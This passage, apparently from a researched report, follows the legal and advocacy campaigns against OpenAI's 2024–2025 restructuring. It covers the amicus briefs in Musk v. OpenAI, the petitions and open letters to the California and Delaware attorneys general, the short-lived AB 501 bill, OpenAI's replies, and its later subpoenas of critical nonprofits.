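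Encode also identified two safeguards that the plan would weaken or remove. One was the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, which a company seeking returns for its investors could hardly keep. The other was the board's power to cancel equity, which a nonprofit holding ordinary shares would not have. Altman had described this power in an October 2022 text message, writing that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI had published the message two weeks before the brief, as part of its public dispute with Musk.

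Finally, Encode argued that control over the development of AGI was itself a charitable asset, and that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing it. Encode again cited OpenAI's own statements. The company had advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation, because money might matter little after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". The argument is clever, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks OpenAI exaggerates what it is building.

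Two well-known computer scientists supported the brief without signing it. Encode (2024) published their statements in a press release dated two days after the filing. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just received a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that OpenAI had enjoyed tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it drop its promises when they became inconvenient would set a bad example for other developers. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the board would be giving up both an ownership interest and its ability to stop OpenAI from endangering humanity.

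Encode told the court that no party's lawyers had written any part of the brief and that only Encode and its own lawyers had paid for it. In 2025, OpenAI cited the brief to justify subpoenaing Encode. If Encode's statement is true, Musk did not pay for the brief, but the statement does not cover Encode's general funding, which OpenAI later wanted to know about.

### Delaware's brief, and what the judge used

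Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, filed her own amicus brief at about the same time. She told the court that her office was investigating the restructuring, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). This was awkward for Musk, because a judge might see less need to intervene for a private donor if the responsible official was already investigating. His lawyers replied that the investigation was welcome but late, and could not protect their clients' interests. They also said that Delaware had already "dropped the regulatory ball", in the words of Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

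The court accepted both briefs and Musk's reply to Delaware, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum post by a non-lawyer.

Neither brief had much visible influence. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Encode or Jennings in her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. She attributed the public-interest argument to Musk's side and cited OpenAI's certificates of incorporation in support of it. She also treated the public interest as dependent on whether a charitable trust existed. That question depended on the founders' emails, about which Encode had no first-hand knowledge.

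Some people worried about AI safety nonetheless found the judge's remarks encouraging, and commenters on the forum discussed filing more amicus briefs. *A different take* argued that this was too hopeful. It said that many readers had taken the judge to be criticising the restructuring itself, when she had said only that if the founders had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, breaking that promise would be wrong.

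### The former employees' argument

On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the judge to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. They were Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Kokotajlo, Girish Sastry, Gretchen Krueger, Jacob Hilton, Jeffrey Wu, Neil Chowdhury, Richard Ngo, Rosemary Campbell, Steven Adler, Todor Markov and William Saunders. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, was local counsel, as he disclosed in *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

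The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Most had job titles related to AI safety, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The group included research and policy leads as well as technical staff. Campbell, often known as Rosie, testified about OpenAI's safety practices at the trial a year later.

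The twelve former employees' argument began with what OpenAI had told its staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* describes the argument in detail. The twelve said that the nonprofit's control was a condition of their working at OpenAI, and that the company had used it to recruit people, especially those who worried about AI safety. Some recruits had reportedly turned down offers from competitors such as Google and Anthropic because they believed that nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical.

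The former employees also cited OpenAI's public commitments, including the Charter and Altman's statement to the Senate that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not investors. They argued that the December plan would weaken the nonprofit's ability to enforce the Charter. Like Encode, they used the promise to stop competing as their example. They wrote that shareholders in control of the business would want it to "race ahead to catch up", perhaps neglecting safety to do so.

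The former employees concluded that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role. According to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, Lessig added that the conversion would betray the employees, donors and others who had supported OpenAI because of its commitments.

Encode had relied on published documents, whereas the twelve former employees could say what OpenAI's leaders had told them at work. Their evidence suggests that OpenAI presented nonprofit control as a serious commitment for years, and that people made career decisions because of it. That is useful to an attorney general deciding what a charity's purpose requires, but it was much less useful to Musk, who had to show what OpenAI's founders had promised him. He left the board in February 2018, and the former employees probably heard most of what they were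 told at OpenAI after that.

### Markov's declaration and OpenAI's reply

Lessig attached a three-page signed declaration by Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. It discussed the exit agreements and Altman's claim that he hadn't known they threatened departing employees' equity. Markov wrote that the episode had convinced him Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about how much he knew.

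Markov concluded that if Altman had lied about the agreements, he was probably also lying about other important matters, including whether OpenAI meant to honour its Charter. Markov had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company.

The declaration is good evidence of why Markov stopped trusting Altman, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, because Markov was interpreting Altman's signature on documents that the public had also seen. The inference from the agreements to Altman's commitment to the Charter is weaker still, since a chief executive might hide an embarrassing contract and still believe in the company's mission.

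OpenAI could easily object that Markov worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

OpenAI did not respond directly to Markov's comments about Altman. In a statement to several news outlets, the company said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It added that a public benefit corporation was the structure used by xAI and by Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

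This missed the main objection. The twelve had said that the nonprofit would lose control, as OpenAI then planned, not that it would disappear. The comparison with competitors shows that a public benefit corporation is an ordinary form for an AI company, and that some of the critics were willing to work for one. But neither Anthropic nor xAI began as a charity, so neither had donors' money or a charitable purpose to protect when it chose that form.

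### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers refused leave to file the brief on 1 May 2025, in a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025). She wrote that the brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

Those issues were narrow because she was ruling on a request by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss many of Musk's claims before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. She let Musk continue with several claims, including fraud and breach of an implied contract, and dismissed others.

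The facts in the employees' brief could hardly have changed this result. Musk had already alleged that the founders promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and the judge had to accept that allegation for the time being, whether or not twelve more people supported it. The brief also could not have saved the claims that failed. For instance, she dismissed his false advertising claim because he had not shown that he relied on OpenAI's public statements, some of which he had helped to write, and what OpenAI told its recruits was irrelevant to that question.

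In the same footnote, the judge also declined OpenAI's request to consider documents from the parties' litigation in state court, which she did not find helpful either.

The judge's reasons do not fully explain why she had accepted Encode's brief, which also contained many facts. People debated this on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. One commenter argued that the employees were trying to get around the rules of evidence by describing meetings, memos and promises, and that Musk could call them as witnesses if he wanted the judge to hear those facts. Encode, the commenter said, had instead offered a view of the public interest that neither side represented. The post's author was not convinced, pointing out that Encode had cited opinion polls and made policy arguments more than legal ones.

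OpenAI and Microsoft withheld consent to Encode's brief, according to Encode's motion.

Timing is probably the better explanation. As another commenter noted, a judge considering a preliminary injunction looks at facts, and the public interest is part of the test. Encode filed while the injunction request was pending. The former employees filed more than five weeks after the judge ruled on it, when she had no reason to decide whether the restructuring was good for the public. A later case in the same court fits this explanation. When Anthropic sought an injunction against the US Department of War in 2026, a different judge accepted five amicus briefs at once and let others file without asking, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026).

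The type of evidence mattered too, especially for Markov. A court would normally hear a former employee's account of Altman's honesty from a witness. Campbell eventually testified, and OpenAI's lawyers were able to question her.

### The association with Musk

Much of the press presented both briefs as support for Musk. Gizmodo covered Hinton's endorsement of Encode's brief under the headline *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Reuters headlined its story on the former employees *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025).

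The headlines were more or less right. Both groups wanted something Musk also wanted, and stopping the restructuring would have helped xAI whatever the groups' motives. The former employees' timing was also unlucky, because two days before they filed their brief, OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a harassment campaign.

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the former employees' brief "confirms what we already knew", and that Altman had used the charitable mission to exploit both Musk and talented staff, according to Ghaffary and Nayak in *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*. Musk's side later listed the former employees among the groups that had joined him in opposing the restructuring, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Lessig declined to comment to Ghaffary and Nayak.

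Encode had tried to limit its association with Musk in advance. The title of its brief limits its support to "the part of" Musk's motion that concerned the restructuring, and its press release does not discuss him. Markov answered more directly in a post on X, writing that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". His financial position makes this fairly believable, since few people would risk their savings to help a billionaire. But both briefs could reach the judge only through Musk's lawsuit, so neither group could avoid the association entirely.

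### The refused brief outside court

The brief had been in the news for almost three weeks when the judge refused it. Reuters, Bloomberg, CNBC and Fortune had covered it, usually with OpenAI's reply. Earlier complaints about the company had often come from anonymous sources, but in this brief twelve people gave their names and described what they had heard at work.

On 5 May, four days after the refusal, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. This was the former employees' main request, but OpenAI credited civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and there is no good evidence that the brief caused the decision.

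The brief may have had more effect by bringing people together. Fortune reported that less than two weeks after filing it, Lessig and five of the twelve former employees signed the Not For Private Gain letter to the two attorneys general. Unlike the judge at that stage, the attorneys general were already deciding whether the nonprofit could give up control, and they could consider what OpenAI had promised its staff.

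## The open letters and appeals to the attorneys general

Encode and the former employees could make their arguments in court only as part of Musk's lawsuit, and most other critics could not go to court. But anyone could write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Public Citizen, a consumer group, began sending letters in January 2024, almost a year before OpenAI published its plan. Two larger campaigns followed in 2025. A coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation wanted to secure the full value of the charity's assets, while the Not For Private Gain group wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the technology.

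### What the officials could do with a letter

San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cites a state law that lets California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigate whether a charity is following its founding documents. He can order people to testify under oath and produce records without filing a lawsuit. In December 2024, before either campaign wrote to him, one of his deputies sent OpenAI a letter about the clauses that dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The campaigners could therefore concentrate on what he should look for and demand.

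OpenAI might have disputed his authority, because courts normally leave a corporation's internal affairs to the state that chartered it, in this case Delaware. The coalition answered that OpenAI had always been headquartered in California and had built up its assets there. OpenAI's lawyers chose not to argue the point while cooperating with both offices.

Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) suggests that the coalition filed a formal petition in April 2025 partly because Bonta would have to respond to it, whereas he could ignore an ordinary letter. In April 2026, Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*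 (2026).

### The bill that became a law about aircraft

Some critics did not want to depend on the attorneys general. On 24 March 2025 Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, filed AB 501, a bill that would have settled the matter by statute. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill did not name OpenAI but covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period. It would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total, or converting into a business corporation or public benefit corporation. OpenAI planned to convert the company beneath its nonprofit, not the nonprofit itself, so the limit on selling assets was probably the bigger threat.

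The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was behind the bill. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus writes that he signed a petition supporting it, along with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. LeCun worked for Meta, one of OpenAI's competitors, but the others had no such obvious interest.

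The bill lasted ten days. On 3 April, Papan replaced its entire text, without announcement, with provisions on aircraft liens. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported the change four days later. Papan's office told KQED that the policy was complex and needed more time and consultation. Marcus suspected lobbying and repeated a rumour that Altman had telephoned Papan, but offered no evidence for it. His suspicion was reasonable, because OpenAI had hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in Sacramento. The official explanation is also plausible, since a bill restricting every large nonprofit of this type could easily have had unintended effects.

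OpenAI focused more on who had backed the bill. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer noted that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity made arguments like Musk's and asked whether the two had links. The group denied any links. OpenAI later filed a complaint with California's campaign-finance regulator, alleging that the group had broken lobbying laws and was hiding ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025).

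### The campaign for the charity's assets

The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works on Latino wealth and economic policy, led the coalition that approached Bonta. In its first letter, sent on 29 January 2025, the coalition asked him to make sure that OpenAI's assets were not "illegally diverted for private gain" (San Francisco Foundation, 2025). Its formal petition followed on 9 April. More than 50 organisations signed it, including large foundations, trade unions and civil rights groups.

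The coalition wanted Bonta to treat OpenAI as California's regulators had treated nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The regulators let those conversions go ahead but required the value of the charitable assets to go into independent foundations. One of these, The California Wellness Foundation, received the charitable assets of the insurer HealthNet, and the foundation's chief executive signed the petition. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED that the group was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit". He wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent charity at the end of the process.

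The petitioners argued that OpenAI had been breaking the law for years. In 2019 it had moved its staff, research and computing resources out of the nonprofit and into the capped-profit company. They accepted that this was legal, if only barely, because the nonprofit controlled the company. But when the board tried to use that control to dismiss Altman in November 2023, people with a financial interest in the company forced the board to back down. The petitioners believed that the nonprofit could no longer protect its assets after that, even if it still had control on paper.

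They also objected that OpenAI had removed a commitment to open-source research from its statement of purpose but kept using money donors had given under the old wording. They argued that the arrangement broke federal tax rules, which forbid a charity to operate for private benefit. They cited reports that Microsoft could take up to 75 per cent of profits until it recovered its investment and 49 per cent after that. The nonprofit would get only 2 per cent until Microsoft reached a cap of $92 billion.

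The signatories asked Bonta to carry out a forensic accounting and then sue to halt the restructuring. They also wanted the lawsuit to establish the value of the nonprofit's assets, including its right to direct the company, at no less than the $97.4 billion that Musk's group had offered. The assets would then go to "new or existing" charities that were fully independent of OpenAI and able to pursue its original purpose. Some of the signatories were charitable foundations, so they may have had an interest in who received the money, although few of them worked on AI safety.

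The coalition's public figures were much higher. Its January press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), gave estimates of up to $157 billion. In April, the foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* raised this to $300 billion. Both figures match reported valuations of all of OpenAI, including the parts belonging to Microsoft, other investors and employees. They make sense as estimates of charitable assets only if everything OpenAI built after 2019 still belonged morally, if not legally, to the charity.

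### The Not For Private Gain letter

Not For Private Gain sent its letter to both attorneys general on 17 April 2025 and published it six days later. The letter was 25 pages long, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was one of its lead authors.

Ten former OpenAI employees signed the letter. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) counted nine because it left out Hedley. The other signatories included three Nobel laureates (Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart), corporate law professors from Harvard and Columbia, and about a dozen people from advocacy groups. The law professors are perhaps the most notable, because the letter mainly concerned directors' duties.

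As Goldman observed, the signatories had a different concern from the San Francisco Foundation's coalition. They thought the nonprofit should not sell control of OpenAI, so they cared little about the price.

Their legal argument began with the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, as amended in 2020, which give its purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Building AGI is one way to pursue this purpose, but not the purpose itself. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, making this point in a 2019 interview.

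The signatories then cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case that Encode had also invoked, on the special duty to advance a charity's purpose. An action that clearly threatens that purpose is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers, and approval by directors with no personal stake does not make it binding. So if giving up control of an AGI developer threatens OpenAI's purpose, its board had no power to agree to it.

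It was still unclear whether losing control was a serious threat, or whether enough money could make up for it. The signatories compared OpenAI's plan for a separate grant-making nonprofit to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison is persuasive if OpenAI is close to building AGI, as Altman had said it was. It is much weaker if OpenAI is one of several similar companies, because control of any one of them might matter less than a very large endowment devoted to AI safety, though OpenAI had not promised to spend the money on that.

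The coalition treated the change to OpenAI's statement of purpose as a breach of trust, whereas Not For Private Gain relied on the new wording. This was sensible, because the 2015 certificate was mostly about funding research and distributing technology, which a charity could do without controlling a company.

### The six safeguards and the thirteen questions

The signatories took the safeguards Altman had described to the Senate in 2023, added the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, and listed six protections that the restructuring would remove or put in doubt. They updated the list in May, after OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

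| Safeguard | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| A cap on investors' profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Rumoured no | No |
| A majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
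| The nonprofit owns AGI if OpenAI builds it | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| The promise to stop competing and assist a safer project | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" means only that OpenAI had not said what it would do. "By default" means that Delaware law would produce this result unless OpenAI wrote something different into its documents. The signatories had shown that OpenAI could drop most of these safeguards, but not that it intended to drop them all.

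Their strongest point was probably about enforcement. Only shareholders, not the attorneys general, could sue a public benefit corporation over how it balanced profit and public benefit, and shareholders would usually want more profit. The San Francisco Foundation's petition added that Delaware law lets only shareholders with a substantial stake bring such a lawsuit.

The signatories asked the attorneys general to put thirteen questions to OpenAI. They wanted to know what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards, and September 2024. They also asked whether the board had approved investments that depended on the restructuring, whether any director would receive shares, and who could act if the new corporation harmed humanity. Finally, they wanted OpenAI's internal estimates of the profits above the caps, which would show how much the nonprofit stood to lose.

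They then asked the officials to stop the restructuring and preserve all six safeguards. They also asked for changes to the board, because the existing safeguards had not stopped OpenAI's managers from trying to eliminate them. They said any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision should be removed, most of the remaining directors should have no direct or indirect interest in the company, and the board should have its own staff and budget.

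In reply, OpenAI told Goldman that some of the former employees who signed the letter now worked at Anthropic. It had said the same about the former employees who joined the brief, and that had been true of Todor Markov. But the group told Goldman that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's case for the restructuring

OpenAI gave its fullest defence in the letter its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May 2025. They were answering the San Francisco Foundation's petition, but much of what they wrote also applies to Not For Private Gain.

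Their main argument was that OpenAI needed more money than its structure allowed it to raise. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, from two years earlier. Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its structure. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable commitment would build AGI instead, and a few powerful people might control it.

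Obsolete said this contradicted an earlier Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. The two claims could both be true, since some investors can refuse a deal while others compete for it. But the Bloomberg report suggests that OpenAI's structure had not stopped it from raising a lot of money.

Not For Private Gain had anticipated the argument about competition. Its signatories accepted that raising money might help OpenAI's mission, but only indirectly, and only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a competitor. They thought the main reason to prefer OpenAI was that a charity controlled it, and the December plan would have ended that control. They also answered the argument that an American company must beat China, saying OpenAI could serve that aim by offering its computers, staff and research to another American company, as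 its Charter envisaged in a related case.

This answer underestimates how much influence OpenAI would lose by falling behind. A charity that controls a second-rate laboratory has little say in how AGI turns out, and the Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective. However, this is an argument for raising capital, and OpenAI's reversal in May weakened the case that it had to end nonprofit control to do so. SoftBank had the right to take back $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed", Obsolete reported. Critics could also take that remark as evidence that the new form of control would do little to restrain investors.

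OpenAI's lawyers also promised that the nonprofit would be richer, with new shares that might make it the best-resourced charity in history. Not For Private Gain had answered an earlier version of this promise by arguing that the nonprofit already owned something valuable, and that swapping it for shares of equal value would not make it richer. That is true, but the nonprofit could sell some of the shares and spend the money within a few years, whereas its claim on profits above the caps might not pay anything for decades.

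OpenAI also cited its public consultation. In April 2025 it had appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work, with members including Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment. The commission asked community groups for their views, and OpenAI noted that it had contacted every petitioner. The California Endowment had signed the petition, so Ross's appointment gave OpenAI a respected adviser from the same charitable circles in California as its critics. But the campaigners were mainly concerned with who would control the company and own its assets, not with the charitable work the commission was appointed to advise on.

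OpenAI also emailed individual members of the coalition, in a friendlier tone than its legal letter, to propose a partnership based on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". Orson Aguilar, who runs LatinoProsperity and helped lead the coalition, forwarded the email to Obsolete. He complained that OpenAI was contacting his members directly while implying to Bonta that they were working with Musk. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that it was independent of other groups and had taken no money from Musk or any other OpenAI competitor.

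The lawyers had stronger answers to some of the petition's legal claims. They pointed out that the health care cases of the 1990s relied on a California statute about health facilities, which did not apply to OpenAI. They wrote that an independent valuation showed the nonprofit had received fair value for the assets it transferred in 2019, and that charities may own businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. They also quoted the former employees' rejected brief, which had called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard", as evidence that the structure was sound.

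They were less fair in accusing the coalition of wrongly claiming that OpenAI would end nonprofit control. As Obsolete pointed out, ending nonprofit control was OpenAI's published plan when the coalition filed its petition on 9 April. OpenAI abandoned the plan almost four weeks later.

### Control in name

Not For Private Gain published its follow-up letter on 12 May 2025, a week after the reversal. Hedley signed it with Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Michael Dorff, the UCLA law professor. They called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction", but thought OpenAI could keep nonprofit control in name while removing most of its substance.

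Not For Private Gain compared the new plan with the capped-profit company's operating agreement, the contract that gave the nonprofit full power to manage the business. A shareholder with a controlling vote would have much less power. The letter cited a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that majority voting power does not in itself put a shareholder in "a position of active control". The new corporation's directors also would not have to put the mission first, regardless of who appointed them.

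The attorneys general would lose power along with the nonprofit, and shareholders were unlikely to take over their role. The authors found no reported case of shareholders enforcing a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission, although the law was more than ten years old.

They proposed that the new corporation's certificate of incorporation fix this by making the mission and Charter the directors' primary duty. To make that duty enforceable, OpenAI could either give the nonprofit at least the powers it already had, including the power to dismiss executives, or set up another form of independent oversight as strong as that of the attorneys general. These requests were modest compared with those in April. The authors mentioned the profit caps and the ownership of AGI only to say that they had not forgotten them.

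OpenAI rejected the criticism in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*: "The nonprofit would continue to have control over the PBC, full stop." A letter from OpenAI's lawyers to Bonta confirmed that the nonprofit could dismiss directors, which press reports had left in doubt. Whitmer told Obsolete that he welcomed this but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had.

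Much of this disagreement was about the meaning of "control." OpenAI meant the power to choose the people who run the company, while its critics meant the power to run it. The power to choose directors matters a lot in ordinary times, because directors whom the nonprofit can remove at any moment have a reason to keep it happy, but it matters less in a crisis. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board had far more authority than the new plan would give it, and it still could not keep Altman out after firing him.

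The reversal did less to meet the demands of the San Francisco Foundation's coalition, which had wanted a charity with no ties to OpenAI to hold the assets. A nonprofit that appointed the corporation's directors and depended on its share price could hardly be independent of it. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two were tied "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* opposed a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, and the group wanted any such payment to go to new, independent charities instead.

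The two campaigns' demands therefore partly conflicted. If Bonta had moved the charity's assets to independent foundations without moving control of the company, the coalition would have gotten most of what it wanted, while Not For Private Gain would have gotten almost nothing. The coalition met with Bonta in May and sent him another letter that summer, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

### An Open Letter to OpenAI

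On 4 August 2025 the campaigns wrote jointly to OpenAI itself. Not For Private Gain organised *An Open Letter to OpenAI* with The Midas Project and the coalition, which had taken the name EyesOnOpenAI and grown to more than 60 organisations. They could agree on this letter more easily than on a remedy because they asked only for information.

According to Encode (2025), the letter put seven questions to OpenAI. They covered:

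- whether it would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first;
- whether the nonprofit would lose power over the company;
- whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest;
- what would happen to the caps on investors' profits;
- whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI;
- whether it would keep to its Charter;
- what the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the company contained.

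The request for the operating agreement was the most practical. OpenAI had quoted parts of the agreement when it suited its case but had never published it in full, so its critics had to argue about the nonprofit's existing powers from excerpts. The question about AGI was timely because OpenAI was renegotiating its contract with Microsoft, which at that point gave Microsoft no rights to AGI.

More than 100 people and groups initially signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI staff members, over 50 professors, and the former OpenAI director Helen Toner. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the actor Stephen Fry gave it some appeal beyond the AI world. The letter later collected more than 10,000 signatures, according to The Midas Project. Ekō, which specialises in mass petitions, ran a separate petition.

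Both attorneys general hold elected office and were deciding on behalf of the public, so a large number of signatures could at least show them that people outside the AI industry and the charitable sector were paying attention. The organisers encouraged this wider interest by arguing that OpenAI's mission made everyone its legal beneficiary. Signatures add nothing to a legal argument, however, and OpenAI had no duty to answer its critics.

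The terms that the attorneys general negotiated in October settled several of the seven questions but did not reveal how much the public had lost when the profit caps were removed. Not For Private Gain noted in its November statement that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of those caps, which made it impossible to judge whether the nonprofit's new stake was a fair exchange.

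## The subpoenas: who received them, what they demanded and what they cost

On 4 August 2025 the campaigns published their joint letter asking OpenAI to explain its restructuring. Within about two weeks, OpenAI's lawyers were using nonparty subpoenas to demand documents from some of the organisers. A nonparty subpoena is a legal demand for evidence from someone outside a lawsuit, and a party's lawyers can issue one without first asking the judge. The recipient may object but has to respond in some way, and usually needs a lawyer to do so.

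### The seven recipients

By 20 October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them as part of Musk v. Altman, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

| Group | Date of subpoena | Individual who also received one | Filing in Musk v. Altman | Campaign | Request particular to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August 2025 | Nathan Calvin, general counsel | Amicus brief | Not For Private Gain; An Open Letter to OpenAI | SB 53 |
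| The Midas Project | 19 August 2025 | Tyler Johnston, founder | None | The OpenAI Files; An Open Letter to OpenAI | Investment in OpenAI by for-profit companies |
| Future of Life Institute | 2 October 2025 | Max Tegmark, president, in August | None reported | None reported | Not public |
| San Francisco Foundation | Not public | None reported | None reported | Petition to California's attorney general; An Open Letter to OpenAI | None reported |
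| Ekō | Not public | None reported | None | Its own public petition | None reported |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Not public | None reported | None | Not For Private Gain | SB 1047 and AB 501 |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Probably by September 2025 | Possibly Jeffrey Gardner | None reported | AB 501 | Not public |

The table includes only groups that came forward, so others may have been subpoenaed. The Tech Oversight Project, which published The OpenAI Files with The Midas Project, had not reported a subpoena. Neither had Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who worked on the Not For Private Gain letter. Page lives in London and joked that the treaty on serving legal papers abroad was protecting him, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*.

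Page also pointed out that Encode was unusual in having filed a brief. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed one, but each had joined a public campaign against the restructuring.

Less is known about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the group behind the California bill that became a law about aircraft. The San Francisco Standard reported in September 2025 that OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* identifies the resident as Jeffrey Gardner, who teaches LSAT preparation, and reports that OpenAI sent him requests too. OpenAI called him a "prop" who was hiding an opponent's identity.

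The innocent explanation for the company's name is that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* attributes this explanation to the elderly couple who own the house, while Gizmodo attributes it to Gardner. Neither article mentions any other evidence connecting Gardner to Musk.

The sources also disagree about some dates. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, implies that Johnston received his subpoena in October 2025. The Verge puts it at 7:07 p.m. on 19 August, the time of a message from his roommate. The August date is much more convincing, and October is probably when most people heard about the subpoenas.

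*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates Encode's subpoena to early August. Calvin remembers it arriving on a Tuesday evening, which would make it the 5th or the 12th. The 12th seems more likely, because one of the requests cites the open letter of 4 August and Calvin had been getting strange calls for days before the papers came.

Gizmodo also says that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's founder. This is probably a mistake, since the more detailed accounts name only Calvin.

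### How the papers arrived

A sheriff's deputy served Calvin with two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for him personally, as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. Calvin told The Verge he was so surprised that he gave the deputy a fist bump and wished him a good night.

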